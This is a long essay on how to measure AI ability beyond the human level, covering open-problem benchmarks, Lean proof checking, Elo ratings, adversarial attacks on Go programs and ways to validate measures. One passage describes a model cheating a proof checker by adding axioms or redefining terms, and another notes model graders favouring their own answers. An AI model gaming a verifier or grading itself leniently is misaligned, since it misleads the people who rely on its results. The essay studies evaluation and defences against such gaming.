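An unsolved problem takes more than stamina, because the solver has no known method to follow. A game gets harder when a better opponent plays. Neither needs an answer key written in advance, and in both a machine can surpass what any person has done.

### Problems with no answer to copy

Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, argue for testing AI on unsolved problems in mathematics because a model can't have seen the solutions in its training data, as it may have seen the answers to an exam. They add that a solution shows directly that AI can advance a field.

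However, it can be hard to know whether a problem is open. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. But GPT-5 had found solutions that were already in print. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list of Erdős problems, had marked the problems as open because he did not know of those papers.

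Even a truly open problem usually has a literature of partial results, so a solver may only need to combine two known techniques or make a small change to one that everyone else missed. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that experts may need time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaged old one. Once someone publishes a solution, the problem also stops protecting against copying, because later models may train on it. Testers can then drop the problems solved before a model's training data ends and compare all models on the rest.

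### Who can check a solution

Without an answer key, someone or something has to judge each solution. For mathematics, one option is Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. Its core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from axioms and earlier steps, no matter who or what wrote it.

People still have to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If somebody leaves out "greater than 2" when writing it in Lean, a model can disprove the statement in one line, because 2 is not the sum of two primes. Lean would accept the disproof, but Goldbach's conjecture would still be open.

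A model might also try to cheat, for example by declaring the conjecture to be an axiom or by redefining "prime". Comparator, a program from the organisation that develops Lean, guards against this. It compares the statement and its definitions with a trusted copy, rejects unapproved axioms, and rechecks the proof with the kernel in a separate environment.

Writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the proof was 18 pages long and a later Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because the Lean version had to include a proof of a deep result that the paper could cite. A model may therefore find a correct argument and still fail a test that requires Lean.

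A tester can avoid proofs by choosing problems whose solution is hard to find but easy to check. For example, a task might ask for four positive whole numbers, none above 7, such that every selection from them has a different sum. Finding them takes some searching, but a program can check the answer 3, 5, 6, 7 instantly. Adamczewski and Bloom object that most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement and don't fit this format. Such a task is also impossible if what it asks for doesn't exist. The organisers of one such benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, estimate that 10% to 40% of their problems are unsolvable for this reason.

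Experts can judge things that Lean can't check, such as whether a proof is readable and credits earlier work. In October 2026, thirty reviewers met for two days to grade five AI systems' answers to ten research problems. First Proof (2026), the project behind the test, reports that the best system solved nine. GPT-6 Astra, used directly, solved seven, but the reviewers found adequate citations in only four of its ten answers. The problems had already been solved, in at most 12 pages each. The reviewers would also have to repeat the grading for every new system.

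### Sixty-eight problems from Erdős

Bloom's website lists 1,217 problems posed by Erdős. In August 2026, when 652 were unsolved, Bloom selected 68 of those for the research organisation Epoch AI. He chose the ones that seemed most interesting and difficult, and included only problems whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A few of the 68 are parts or versions of the same problem.

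In the resulting benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, a model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. It gets one attempt per problem, which ends when it has spent $300 or worked for 72 hours. It has no human help or internet access, but it can search a collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. In the first results, published on 1 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

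Astra also disproved a third conjecture in that run, but the solution didn't count because it had cost $405 at the correct prices. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices during the run, so the researchers used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. As a result, the budget meter Astra used to pace its work showed too much money left, and Astra might have worked differently with the right figure.

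Epoch AI also made many less systematic attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and different set-ups. Counting every attempt, Astra solved five of the 68:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
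| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. The researchers tried 56 of the other 63 problems two to five times each, without success. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, so its 3% score probably owed little to luck, but a larger budget would have raised it.

Problem 1 dates from 1931. The task is to find how small the largest of n positive whole numbers can be if every selection of them has a different sum, as with 3, 5, 6, 7. The powers of 2 satisfy this with a largest number of 2^(n−1), and Erdős conjectured that the largest number can never fall below some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra proved that it can fall below any fixed fraction of 2^n, however small, when n is large enough.

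### Counting the failures

Before this benchmark, most evidence about AI and open problems came from announcements. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that people announce successes but not failures, so nobody knows the success rate. In January 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* described a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems. The database showed success rates of only 1% to 2%, mostly on the easier problems.

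On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with results on 372 problems, all from an unreleased model. This time it gave the number of problems attempted, about 4,000 according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases for another 27%. That makes about 234 claimed full solutions, or 6% of the problems attempted.

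Complete Lean proofs accompany 42% of the results. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others. thezvi reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that none of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof. We would expect this if Lean catches errors, but because 58% of the results lack complete Lean proofs, it would also happen by chance about one time in five.

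The 6% can't be compared directly with Astra's 3%, because the problems were different and OpenAI did not require a Lean proof. OpenAI also did not release most of the prompts or the computing time for each problem. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland says claims that a single agent solved a problem in one go should be treated as unverified until others can replicate the results with the model. A proof can be correct even if such a claim is false, but estimating the model's ability requires knowing how much help and computation it had.

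The release also solved many of Epoch AI's 68 problems at once. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, lists 17 as solved by 29 October, including some solved by people and by AI systems outside the benchmark. A fixed set of 68 problems therefore has a top score, which systems may reach. The organisers can replace solved problems, because the supply of open ones is much harder to exhaust, but scores on the old and new sets will not be directly comparable.

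### Unanswered questions from the web

Most unsolved questions outside mathematics can't be stated in Lean. *UQ* (Nie, Liu et al., 2025) collects 500 unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, on subjects from physics to mythology. Some ask for the title of a science fiction book that a user only partly remembers. The researchers started with about three million questions and kept those that were at least two years old and had many views and votes. Models then removed questions that looked vague or too easy, and people made the final selection.

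The researchers' *validator* uses other models to screen the answers. These models work out what question an answer would fit, look for factual and logical errors, and judge whether the answer is correct. The validator repeats each check and rejects the answer if any run finds a problem. OpenAI's o3-pro did best, with answers to 15% of the questions passing.

For 144 of the 500 questions, at least one model's answer passed. Experts or the people who asked the questions checked the answers to 91 of these and accepted answers to only ten. Most of the answers they checked were wrong, and many cited references that do not exist. This sample may be somewhat unfair to the models, because it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right.

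A trial on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where the answers are known, helps explain the low yield. A validator based on the model o3 passed 34% of the right answers, but only 31% of the answers it passed were right. Since about 13% of all the answers in the trial were right, it must have passed about 11% of the wrong ones. If a model got only 2% of a harder set right, 20 of every 1,000 answers would be right. At the same pass rates, the validator would pass about 7 of these and about 110 of the 980 wrong ones, so only 6% of the answers it passed would be right. A pass therefore becomes weaker evidence as questions get harder, unless the validator improves.

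Nie and colleagues also found that models tended to overrate answers, often favouring their own or those of models from the same developer. The elaborate validator largely removed this bias. But the ranking of five models changed unpredictably from one validator to another, so the researchers base their public ranking on answers that people have verified.

### How hard is an unsolved problem?

Solving an unsolved problem is evidence of ability only if people have tried hard to solve it and failed, which makes human effort the measure of difficulty again. Most pairs of 50-digit numbers, for example, have never been multiplied, so each of their products is in a sense an unsolved problem, but a cheap computer could calculate any of them immediately.

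Many open problems have had little attention. Bloom had earlier criticised the use of his list as a benchmark because many of the problems that AI solved were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, an earlier collection of open problems, likewise asked how hard people had tried to solve the Erdős problems that AI had solved. Nie and colleagues admit that some of their 500 questions may be unanswered only because nobody competent has looked at them.

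Bloom tried to avoid neglected problems when he chose the 68, and most of them have received much attention in recent decades. But a problem that has resisted long effort may still have a simple solution. Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, concerns networks of points joined by links. A tree is a connected network with no loops. The conjecture states that if n is at least k, a network of n points with more than (k − 2)n/2 links contains every tree of k points. This is obvious for k = 3, because the only tree is a chain of three points, and in a network with more than n/2 links some point must have two of them. The general case stayed open for 64 years.

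Astra proved it by counting. Put the n points in any order, then mark one of the points that are linked to the first. Each point comes first in (n − 1)! orders, and the numbers of links at the points add up to twice the number of links, m. There are therefore 2m(n − 1)! ways to choose an order and a mark. Astra showed by induction that a network without the tree allows at most (k − 2)n! ways. So

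2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!, and hence m ≤ (k − 2)n/2

A network with more links than that must contain the tree. Bloom calls the proof surprisingly short and elegant. He considers the proof of problem 571 the hardest of the five, though in August nobody could have reliably said which of the two was harder.

The choice of problems also affects comparisons. People scored zero on the 68 problems in August 2026 because Bloom chose only problems that nobody had solved, so Astra's 3% does not show that it is a better mathematician than people. The selection also works against AI, because it excludes the three to five Erdős problems of this calibre that Bloom estimates AI had already solved. Bloom also chose seven problems from one of his favourite subjects, and a single new idea might solve several of them.

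A tester can judge difficulty better by using research that people have already completed, but the test then has a top score. *ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach, although its name suggests a test of superintelligence. The benchmark has 60 research projects in 11 scientific fields, each with a reference result that a program can reproduce. In one, a system receives observations of a changing pattern and has to find a mathematical model that predicts what happens next. Scores go up to 100, and a system can earn partial marks, whereas an incomplete proof in Lean earns nothing.

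Zhou and colleagues gave each system the same projects with different amounts of guidance. The average score was 50.91 with full instructions, 29.10 with only a description of the method, and 26.62 with just the goal and the data. The systems therefore had more trouble turning a method into a working procedure than choosing one. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest setting, had the best score without guidance on the method, at 51.60. The published results do not include GPT-6 Astra. A score of 100 would show that a system can match reference results that people had already produced, which is well short of outperforming large groups of experts.

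### Ratings that can pass every human

Games avoid the problem of unknown difficulty because a player's results against other players show how strong it is. The usual way to turn results into a scale is the *Elo rating*, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, who developed it for chess. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score in a game is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

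where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 1/2. If A is rated 400 points higher, this gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−1)) = 1/1.1, or 0.91. A should therefore score about 91 points in 100 games. With a gap of 800 points, the expected score rises to 0.99.

After each game, A's rating changes by K(S − E_A), where S is A's actual score, E_A is its expected score, and K is a constant such as 20. If A beats the weaker player, as expected, it gains only 1.8 points, but if it loses, it drops 18.2. Ratings stop drifting when players score about as well as the formula predicts.

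The Elo formula does not refer to people or set a highest rating. Suppose the best human player has a rating of 2,800 and a program averages 0.91 points per game against that player. The program's rating should settle at about 3,200. A second program that averages 0.91 against the first should reach 3,600 without ever playing a person. The human record in chess is 2,882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014, while the best programs have ratings above 3,500 on lists based on games between programs.

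The rules of a game can still limit ratings. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, so neither can outscore the other. As chess programs approach perfect play, more of their games end in draws, and a better program has less room to raise its rating. Success at chess also shows little about other abilities, as Legg and Hutter argued about Deep Blue.

In August 2025 Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for data science competitions, opened Game Arena, where general-purpose language models play against each other. OpenAI's o3 won the first chess tournament, beating xAI's Grok 4 in the final. The organisers have since added poker and Werewolf, a game of bluffing. A model can win a chess tournament of this kind and still lose to an ordinary chess program, because it only has to beat other language models.

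Chatbot Arena also ranks language models on an Elo-like scale, but it uses human votes instead of games. Two models answer the same request, and a person votes for the better answer. The ratings have no upper limit, but they measure what voters prefer. If voters can't tell which of two proofs is correct, a model gains no rating advantage from writing the correct one. Nie and colleagues add that people can manipulate such votes.

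### When a weaker player beats a stronger one

A single rating works best if a player who beats B also beats everyone B beats. Rock, paper, scissors shows how this can fail. Suppose program A scores 0.91 against B, B scores 0.91 against C, and C scores 0.91 against A. If all three play each other equally often, they get the same rating, and the formula predicts an even match every time, even though every match is one-sided.

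The ranking then depends on which other programs are in the pool. The table shows each program's average score if somebody enters an identical copy of one of them and every program plays every other equally often. Copies score 0.5 against each other.

| Pool | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| With a second copy of A | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| With a second copy of B | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
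| With a second copy of C | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

The ratings follow the same order, so any of the three can come first even though none of them changes how it plays. This matters in an arena where developers enter several versions of the same model.

Even without cycles, a rating has meaning only within its pool. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave all the predictions unchanged. People and programs earned their ratings in separate pools, so a rating of 3,500 on a list of programs is not exactly 618 points above Carlsen's record. Placing both on one scale requires games between people and programs.

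The best-known example of a cycle comes from Go. By 2022, programs such as KataGo played far better than any person. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained specifically to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, which corresponds to a lead of about 600 Elo points. Human amateurs could easily beat the new program, but KataGo beat every amateur who played normally.

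The new program won by letting KataGo's stones form a ring around one of the new program's groups and then slowly surrounding the ring. KataGo did not defend the ring until it was too late. The same attack worked on other leading Go programs. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program without help from a computer.

In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three ways to fix this weakness: training KataGo on hand-made examples of such positions, repeatedly training a defender against new attackers, and replacing the type of neural network KataGo uses. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood attackers newly trained to beat them.

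KataGo's rating accurately summarized its results against ordinary opponents, but it didn't reveal this weakness because no player in the pool could exploit it. Hibbard's hierarchy is stricter, since an agent fails a level if a single opponent in it keeps winning. Testers can't try every possible Go player, but they can publish the results of each pairing as well as the ratings, and train new opponents to look for weaknesses before anyone calls a system superhuman.

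## Whether these measures can be validated

None of the proposed measures of general or superhuman AI does without people entirely. They come in at different points, as the table shows.

| Measure | Who chose the tasks? | What sets the scale? | What checks the answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-domain AGI score | Psychologists, for human subjects | A well-educated adult, at 100% | Human graders |
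| Humanity's Last Exam | Experts | The percentage correct | The experts' own answers |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Designers, who kept games that people could finish | The number of actions people needed | The rules of each game |
| Universal intelligence | Nobody: it covers every computable environment | Program length on a chosen reference machine | Rewards from the environment |
| Anytime test | A generator, within limits set by the designers | Average reward | Rewards from the environment |
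| Hibbard's hierarchy | Nobody: it covers every opponent up to a given memory size | The highest level mastered | The rules of the guessing game |
| KoLMogorov Test | Researchers, who chose the data and wrote a generator | Program length compared with gzip | Running the program |
| SuperARC | Researchers, who chose sequences of increasing complexity | Estimated complexity | The true sequence |
| Tower of Hanoi | The tester, who chose the puzzle | The number of disks | A checking program |
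| FrontierMath Erdős | Erdős and Bloom | The number of problems solved | Lean, using statements that people wrote |
| UQ | Users of question-and-answer sites | The number of questions answered | Models, then people |
| Ratings from games between programs | Whoever invented the game | Results against other programs | The rules of the game |

A test that doesn't rely on human judgement can still measure nothing of interest. For example, a contest to print the digit 7 as many times as possible in a second would need no human scale or answer key, but winning it would not show intelligence. Each measure therefore needs evidence that it tracks the ability it is named after.

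Evidence that these measures are valid is hard to get. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a practical test of universal intelligence, but in a 2011 trial of a prototype, a simple learning program did as well as people. The researchers blamed the test because they were already sure that people were more intelligent. Nobody can be as sure which of two leading AI models is more intelligent, or how to rank a system that surpasses people.

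### The dilemma

If a new measure ranks AI models in the same order as existing benchmarks, it seems to add little. If it ranks them differently, its designers have to show that the new measure is right and the benchmarks are wrong, without using the benchmarks as evidence.

Agreement with existing benchmarks would be stronger evidence for a new measure if those benchmarks were well validated, but in the review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues, nearly half of the articles offered no evidence of validity. A new measure that agrees with such a benchmark may share its faults. Many of the benchmarks that a human-agnostic test might replace are also no better supported than the test, which is a reason to moderate the demand for proof that it is valid.

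Early makers of thermometers faced a similar problem, because they wanted an instrument that would correct people's sense of heat but could check it only against that sense. A thermometer had to show that boiling water is hotter than ice, which nobody doubted. People could then trust it over their senses when the same lukewarm water felt hot to a cold hand and cool to a warm one, because there was an explanation for the disagreement and other thermometers gave the same reading. People could come to trust a measure of AI ability in the same way, if it agreed with other evidence in clear cases and there were good explanations for any disagreement elsewhere.

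### Agreement: compression and benchmark scores

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, compared how well 31 language models compress text with how well they do on 12 benchmarks. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, so they calculated how many bits each model would need per character:

bits per character = −log₂ (probability the model gives the whole text) / number of characters

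A model that needs 600 bits for 1,000 characters scores 0.6, and lower is better. The texts were web pages, computer code and mathematics papers, with roughly 100 to 130 million characters of each. They were all recent, so the models were unlikely to have trained on them.

The benchmarks covered knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematics. Across all three areas, a model's average score correlated with its bits per character at −0.93, so compression accounted for about 86% of the variation in scores. A straight line predicted the average score with a typical error of about three percentage points. Within each area, the correlation was about −0.95.

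The correlation was much weaker when the researchers compared mathematics scores with the compression of web pages, or knowledge scores with the compression of code. This suggests that compression measures several abilities, each tied to its own kind of text, more than it measures one general ability. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) questions whether the relation holds uniformly for code, which has strict syntax and none of the ambiguity of ordinary language.

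A high correlation does not show that compression is intelligence, since compression and benchmark scores could both mainly reflect a model's size and training. Compression still has practical advantages. It needs no answer key, and testers can replace the text whenever it may have leaked into training data. It can also distinguish between models whose benchmark scores are too close to separate them. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, average accuracy had passed 80% and scores were bunching together. But using compression beyond the benchmarks' range means extrapolating a linear relationship that cannot hold indefinitely, because no score can exceed 100%.

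Three of Alibaba's Qwen models were exceptions to the line, doing better in mathematics than their compression predicted. Huang and colleagues separately tested for contamination by looking at the words in a question to which a model gives the lowest probability. If even those probabilities are fairly high, the model was probably trained on the question. The results suggested that the Qwen models had trained on material from two of the mathematics benchmarks, so the researchers excluded these models from the mathematics comparison. Here compression and the benchmarks disagreed, and the contamination test supported the compression measure.

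The Deepseek-coder models also scored above the line, on coding benchmarks. Huang and colleagues suspected that private training data resembling the benchmarks had raised the models' scores, but had no reliable way to check. Without a third source of evidence, nobody could tell whether the benchmarks overstated the models' ability or compression understated it.

The method works only for *base models*, which have learned to predict text but have not had the further training that turns them into assistants. After that training, a model no longer predicts arbitrary text well. Companies' claims about AGI concern the finished systems, which this measure does not cover.

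### Disagreement: SuperARC and the Epoch Capabilities Index

The clearest conflict is between SuperARC and the Epoch Capabilities Index. *SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the latest versions of language models "often regress" on its test. Epoch AI's index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number, shows rapid progress. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The best score rose from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, it has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

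These findings conflict less than they seem to. Epoch AI draws its trend line through models that set a record when they came out, so a newer version that did worse would not appear on it. The full table includes such versions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 in its March 2025 version, 143.0 in May and 145.8 in June. GPT-4 fell from 126.2 to 121.9 between March and June 2023.

Both drops could be noise, because the 90% uncertainty intervals overlap. For the leading models, these intervals extend about three points either way. If a new version is truly three points better than the old one, and the errors in the two scores are independent, the new version will still score lower about one time in eight. A report of frequent declines on SuperARC is therefore hard to interpret without an estimate of how many would occur by chance.

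If some of the declines are real, either the index overstates progress because developers train for popular benchmarks, or SuperARC measures something that matters little for other tasks. The two rankings alone can't show which explanation is right, but a tester could take pairs of models that they rank in opposite orders and see which model in each pair does better on new tasks that neither SuperARC nor the index includes.

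### Predicting success on new tasks

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tested a measure in roughly this way in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. The team includes Hernández-Orallo but is not the one that made ASI-Bench. They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands of whoever answers it, in areas such as reasoning, knowledge and social understanding. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to "5 or above", with written descriptions and examples of the levels.

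A question about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away may be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for working with quantities. A separate scale, *volume*, rises with the time a competent person would need. Putting ten easy additions into one question raises its volume but not its demand for quantitative reasoning. The method can therefore separate endurance from ability, unlike a test that only adds disks to the Tower of Hanoi.

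GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales. On a sample of questions, its agreement with the consensus of five people averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models.

A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it gets half the questions right. The researchers use only questions on which no other demand is higher, so that other demands don't distort the result. Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If a tester added hundreds of copies of the hardest questions, that percentage would fall below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3.

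The estimate uses only the model's own results, so it does not change when other models appear. This solves part of a problem that Dowe and Hernández-Orallo had raised years earlier, the lack of a normative population of machines for working out how hard an item is. But the solution relies on descriptions that people wrote rather than on program length.

The main evidence for the scales is that they predict which questions a model will get right. For each model, the researchers trained a simple statistical predictor on the 18 demand levels and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They compared it with a predictor that used numerical summaries of the words in each question, and with a language model trained to predict success from the question's text. The table shows how often each predictor gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than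 to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Questions to predict | Demand levels | Trained language model | Word summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| Tasks left out of the training | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| Benchmarks left out of the training | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

On familiar tasks, the predictor based on demand levels is no more accurate than the trained language model, although it takes four seconds to train instead of 300 hours. It is more accurate on new tasks and benchmarks, where its predicted probabilities had an average error of about 0.02 and 0.04 respectively. A model's average score can't predict which questions the model will get right, because it gives every question the same chance of success.

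This is better evidence of validity than most benchmarks have, but the drop on new benchmarks came mainly from reasoning models. For GPT-4o, the figure fell from 0.882 on familiar tasks to 0.826 on new benchmarks. For o1, which answered the most questions correctly of the 15 models, it fell from 0.853 to 0.710. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the questions are too easy for the best models, which answered a good share of the level-5 questions correctly. They propose extending the scales with a second set of descriptions from level 5 up to "10 or above", which would require writing those descriptions and finding questions to match.

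All 20 benchmarks consist of text questions whose answers people know, so the scales' success in predicting results on them does not show that the scales would predict anything beyond the human range. When two measures are compared, the result also depends on which new tasks are chosen. The Epoch Capabilities Index would probably predict results on new exam questions better, while SuperARC might do better on new number sequences. Such a comparison shows which measure is more useful for particular tasks, but people still have to decide which tasks they care about. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the scales to choose small samples of benchmark questions, but it also relies on ratings by GPT-4o, so it is not an independent check of the ratings.

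### Groups whose order is already known

The 2011 trial was a *known-groups check*, which tests whether a measure reproduces an order that hardly anyone disputes. Legg and Veness's test passed such a check when it ranked simple learning programs in the expected order. The scales of Zhou and colleagues also pass, because the old model Babbage-002 scores very low on them and o1 gets some of the highest scores.

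Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues cite an earlier study that applied the complexity estimates behind SuperARC to random-looking sequences that people of different ages had made up. People were best at this at age 25 and got worse later, which the researchers consider compatible with what psychologists know about ageing. This supports using the estimates on people but, as with any human test, does not show whether the estimates measure the same ability in a machine.

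Known-groups checks catch gross errors, but a measure can easily pass them without measuring intelligence. For example, ordering models by release date also puts Babbage-002 below o1. The checks also require agreement on how the systems rank, which is missing in the disputes that a new measure is supposed to settle.

A tester can check a measure by creating versions of a system that should differ in ability. A chess program given ten seconds per move should be stronger than the same program given one second, and games between the two can confirm it even if no person understands the moves. A measure of general ability should likewise rank a model above a copy with less time to reason. This check works above the human level because it compares two versions of one system.

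Even this expectation can fail. On ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra did worse with low reasoning than with none. In the other harness, it did slightly better with low reasoning, so the Standard harness is a more likely cause of the drop than the reasoning itself.

### Separating the scoring method from the systems it ranks

A measure is poor evidence that one system is better than another if it shares a method with the winner. In one SuperARC experiment, specialised prediction models had to predict the last digit of binary sequences. The researchers used the coding theorem method and the block decomposition method to identify sequences with a hidden regularity. The best model predicted the last digit correctly for 70% of these sequences, and two others barely reached 50%. The same two methods were the "gold standard" for the comparison, and the hybrid system that the paper reports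 as superior follows the same principles.

We expect such a system to do well here regardless of its general ability. The comparison would be fairer if another team generated the sequences with a different kind of program and kept the generator secret until both sides had submitted their predictions.

Zhou and colleagues have a milder version of the problem. GPT-4o rated the questions and was also one of the 15 models tested, and its successes on familiar tasks were the easiest to predict. Its role as rater is probably not the main reason, because it was also the easiest model to predict with the two methods that did not use its ratings. Comparing the methods helps test whether GPT-4o rated questions by how hard they were for itself, and SuperARC would benefit from a similar comparison.

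Ratings from games are more independent than the grading of unsolved questions in UQ. The rules of a game determine who won, and no player helps score it. In UQ, the models that graded answers tended to favour their own.

### Can theory replace validation?

Supporters of measures based on algorithmic information theory can reply that these measures need no such checks, just as the definition of a prime number does not need to agree with popular opinion. In the announcement from King's College London, Zenil calls SuperARC "a step towards an objective, universal test". The SuperARC paper argues that optimal prediction is the natural standard for superintelligence, and that algorithmic information theory is the accepted mathematics of optimal prediction.

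The theory supports putting Solomonoff's ideal predictor at the top of the scale. But all real systems are far from that ideal, and the theory does not determine which of two imperfect systems is closer to it. The answer depends on the reference machine, the method for estimating complexity and the sample of sequences, all of which researchers have to choose. Empirical tests are needed to find out whether the resulting ranking predicts anything else.

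Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical arguments may hold only under idealised conditions, such as unlimited data, and that their framework does not capture all aspects of human cognition. They also do not necessarily expect people to do well on their tasks. If people do poorly, a low score would be weak evidence against a claim of AGI, because the system could still match people.

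They answer that people could solve the tasks in principle, without time limits, so the tasks arguably fall within the full range of human capabilities. This stretches the definition of AGI a long way, because a person with unlimited time, paper and patience can carry out the steps of any computer program by hand. Every computable task would then count as something people can do.

Theory is more useful for ruling measures out than for confirming them. If one system does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some, a measure that ranks it lower is wrong, and no experiment is needed to show it.

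### When nobody can check the answers

A system that surpasses people may give answers that no person can verify. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, propose looking for answers that contradict each other. For example, a chess program should give equivalent positions the same value, and a tester can check this without knowing the best move. They found that a strong chess program broke this rule, and that some of GPT-4's forecasts had sports records getting worse over time, although a record can only stay the same or improve.

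A contradiction can also show the minimum size of a model's error. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that a treaty will last ten years and, when asked separately, a 60% chance that it will not. The true probabilities must add up to 100%, but the model's add up to 130%. Even a tester who knows nothing about the treaty can therefore conclude that the two errors total at least 30 points, so at least one answer is wrong by 15 points or more.

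Consistency does not show that a model's answers are right. A model that answered 50% to every yes-or-no question would pass the treaty check, but its answers would be uninformative. One that consistently applied a false theory could pass many more checks. Developers could also train a model to pass the particular checks a tester uses. And if two models both pass, the checks don't show which is better.

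Consistency checks can therefore refute a claim that a system is reliable, but they can't establish that it is superhuman. They remain useful when a system already scores highly on another measure. A chess program rated far above any person may still contradict itself about equivalent positions, and these contradictions show testers where to look for weaknesses like those opponents found in KataGo.

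### One scale or many

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that intelligence has no single scale, although any measure that gives each system a single number assumes one. Much like Legg and Hutter, they take general intelligence to mean using information to reach varied goals in varied environments. But they think that any way of sorting and weighting the many possible goals and environments is arbitrary, and that for every formula that gives a precise score, another that is about equally plausible will give a very different one.

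In the example with three environments, changing the weights reversed the ranking of the two agents, although neither agent's behavior changed. No experiment on the agents could show which weights were right.

Using people as the standard does not avoid the problem. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that humans are good at learning languages but slow at arithmetic, and that in most environments in the universe all our plans would fail at once. They expect AI to have what they call *strange intelligence*, which combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. If so, a model that miscounts coffee mugs might still have outstanding general intelligence, and a model's excellent IQ score would not justify assumptions about its other abilities.

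The evidence from language models partly supports them. Huang and colleagues needed different texts to predict different abilities. Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge depends mostly on a model's size, while training in step-by-step reasoning improves logic, mathematics and, surprisingly, the understanding of other minds. A large model may therefore know more than a smaller one that reasons better. However, a single number summarises benchmark scores quite well, given the correlation of −0.93 between average scores and average compression. This may be only because today's language models resemble each other and improve in many areas at once, in which case we could not assume the same of a very different kind of system.

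The argument still allows some comparisons. If one system is at least as good as another at every ability, and better at one or more, it scores higher with any positive weights. Most definitions of superintelligence require outperforming people in virtually all domains, so a claim of superintelligence needs evidence about each of a long list of abilities, but not a single scale. A claim that a system is "twice as intelligent as a person", or slightly above the human level overall, does need a single scale.

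Chen and colleagues, who hold that AGI is already here, also do without a single scale. Daily Nous reports that they accept there is no sharp threshold for general intelligence, but argue that people can recognise clear cases. In their view, people infer each other's understanding from conversation and problem-solving, not by looking inside each other's heads. They argue that "no single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates", and that the same should apply to machines.

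Evidence that a system is generally intelligent accumulates more slowly if the tests could all be misleading for the same reason. Suppose a generally intelligent system is three times as likely as other systems to pass each of five tests. If a system passes all five and the results are independent, the evidence in favour is 3^5, or 243 to 1. But if the tests are so alike that any system that passes one will pass them all, five passes provide no more evidence than one, which is 3 to 1.

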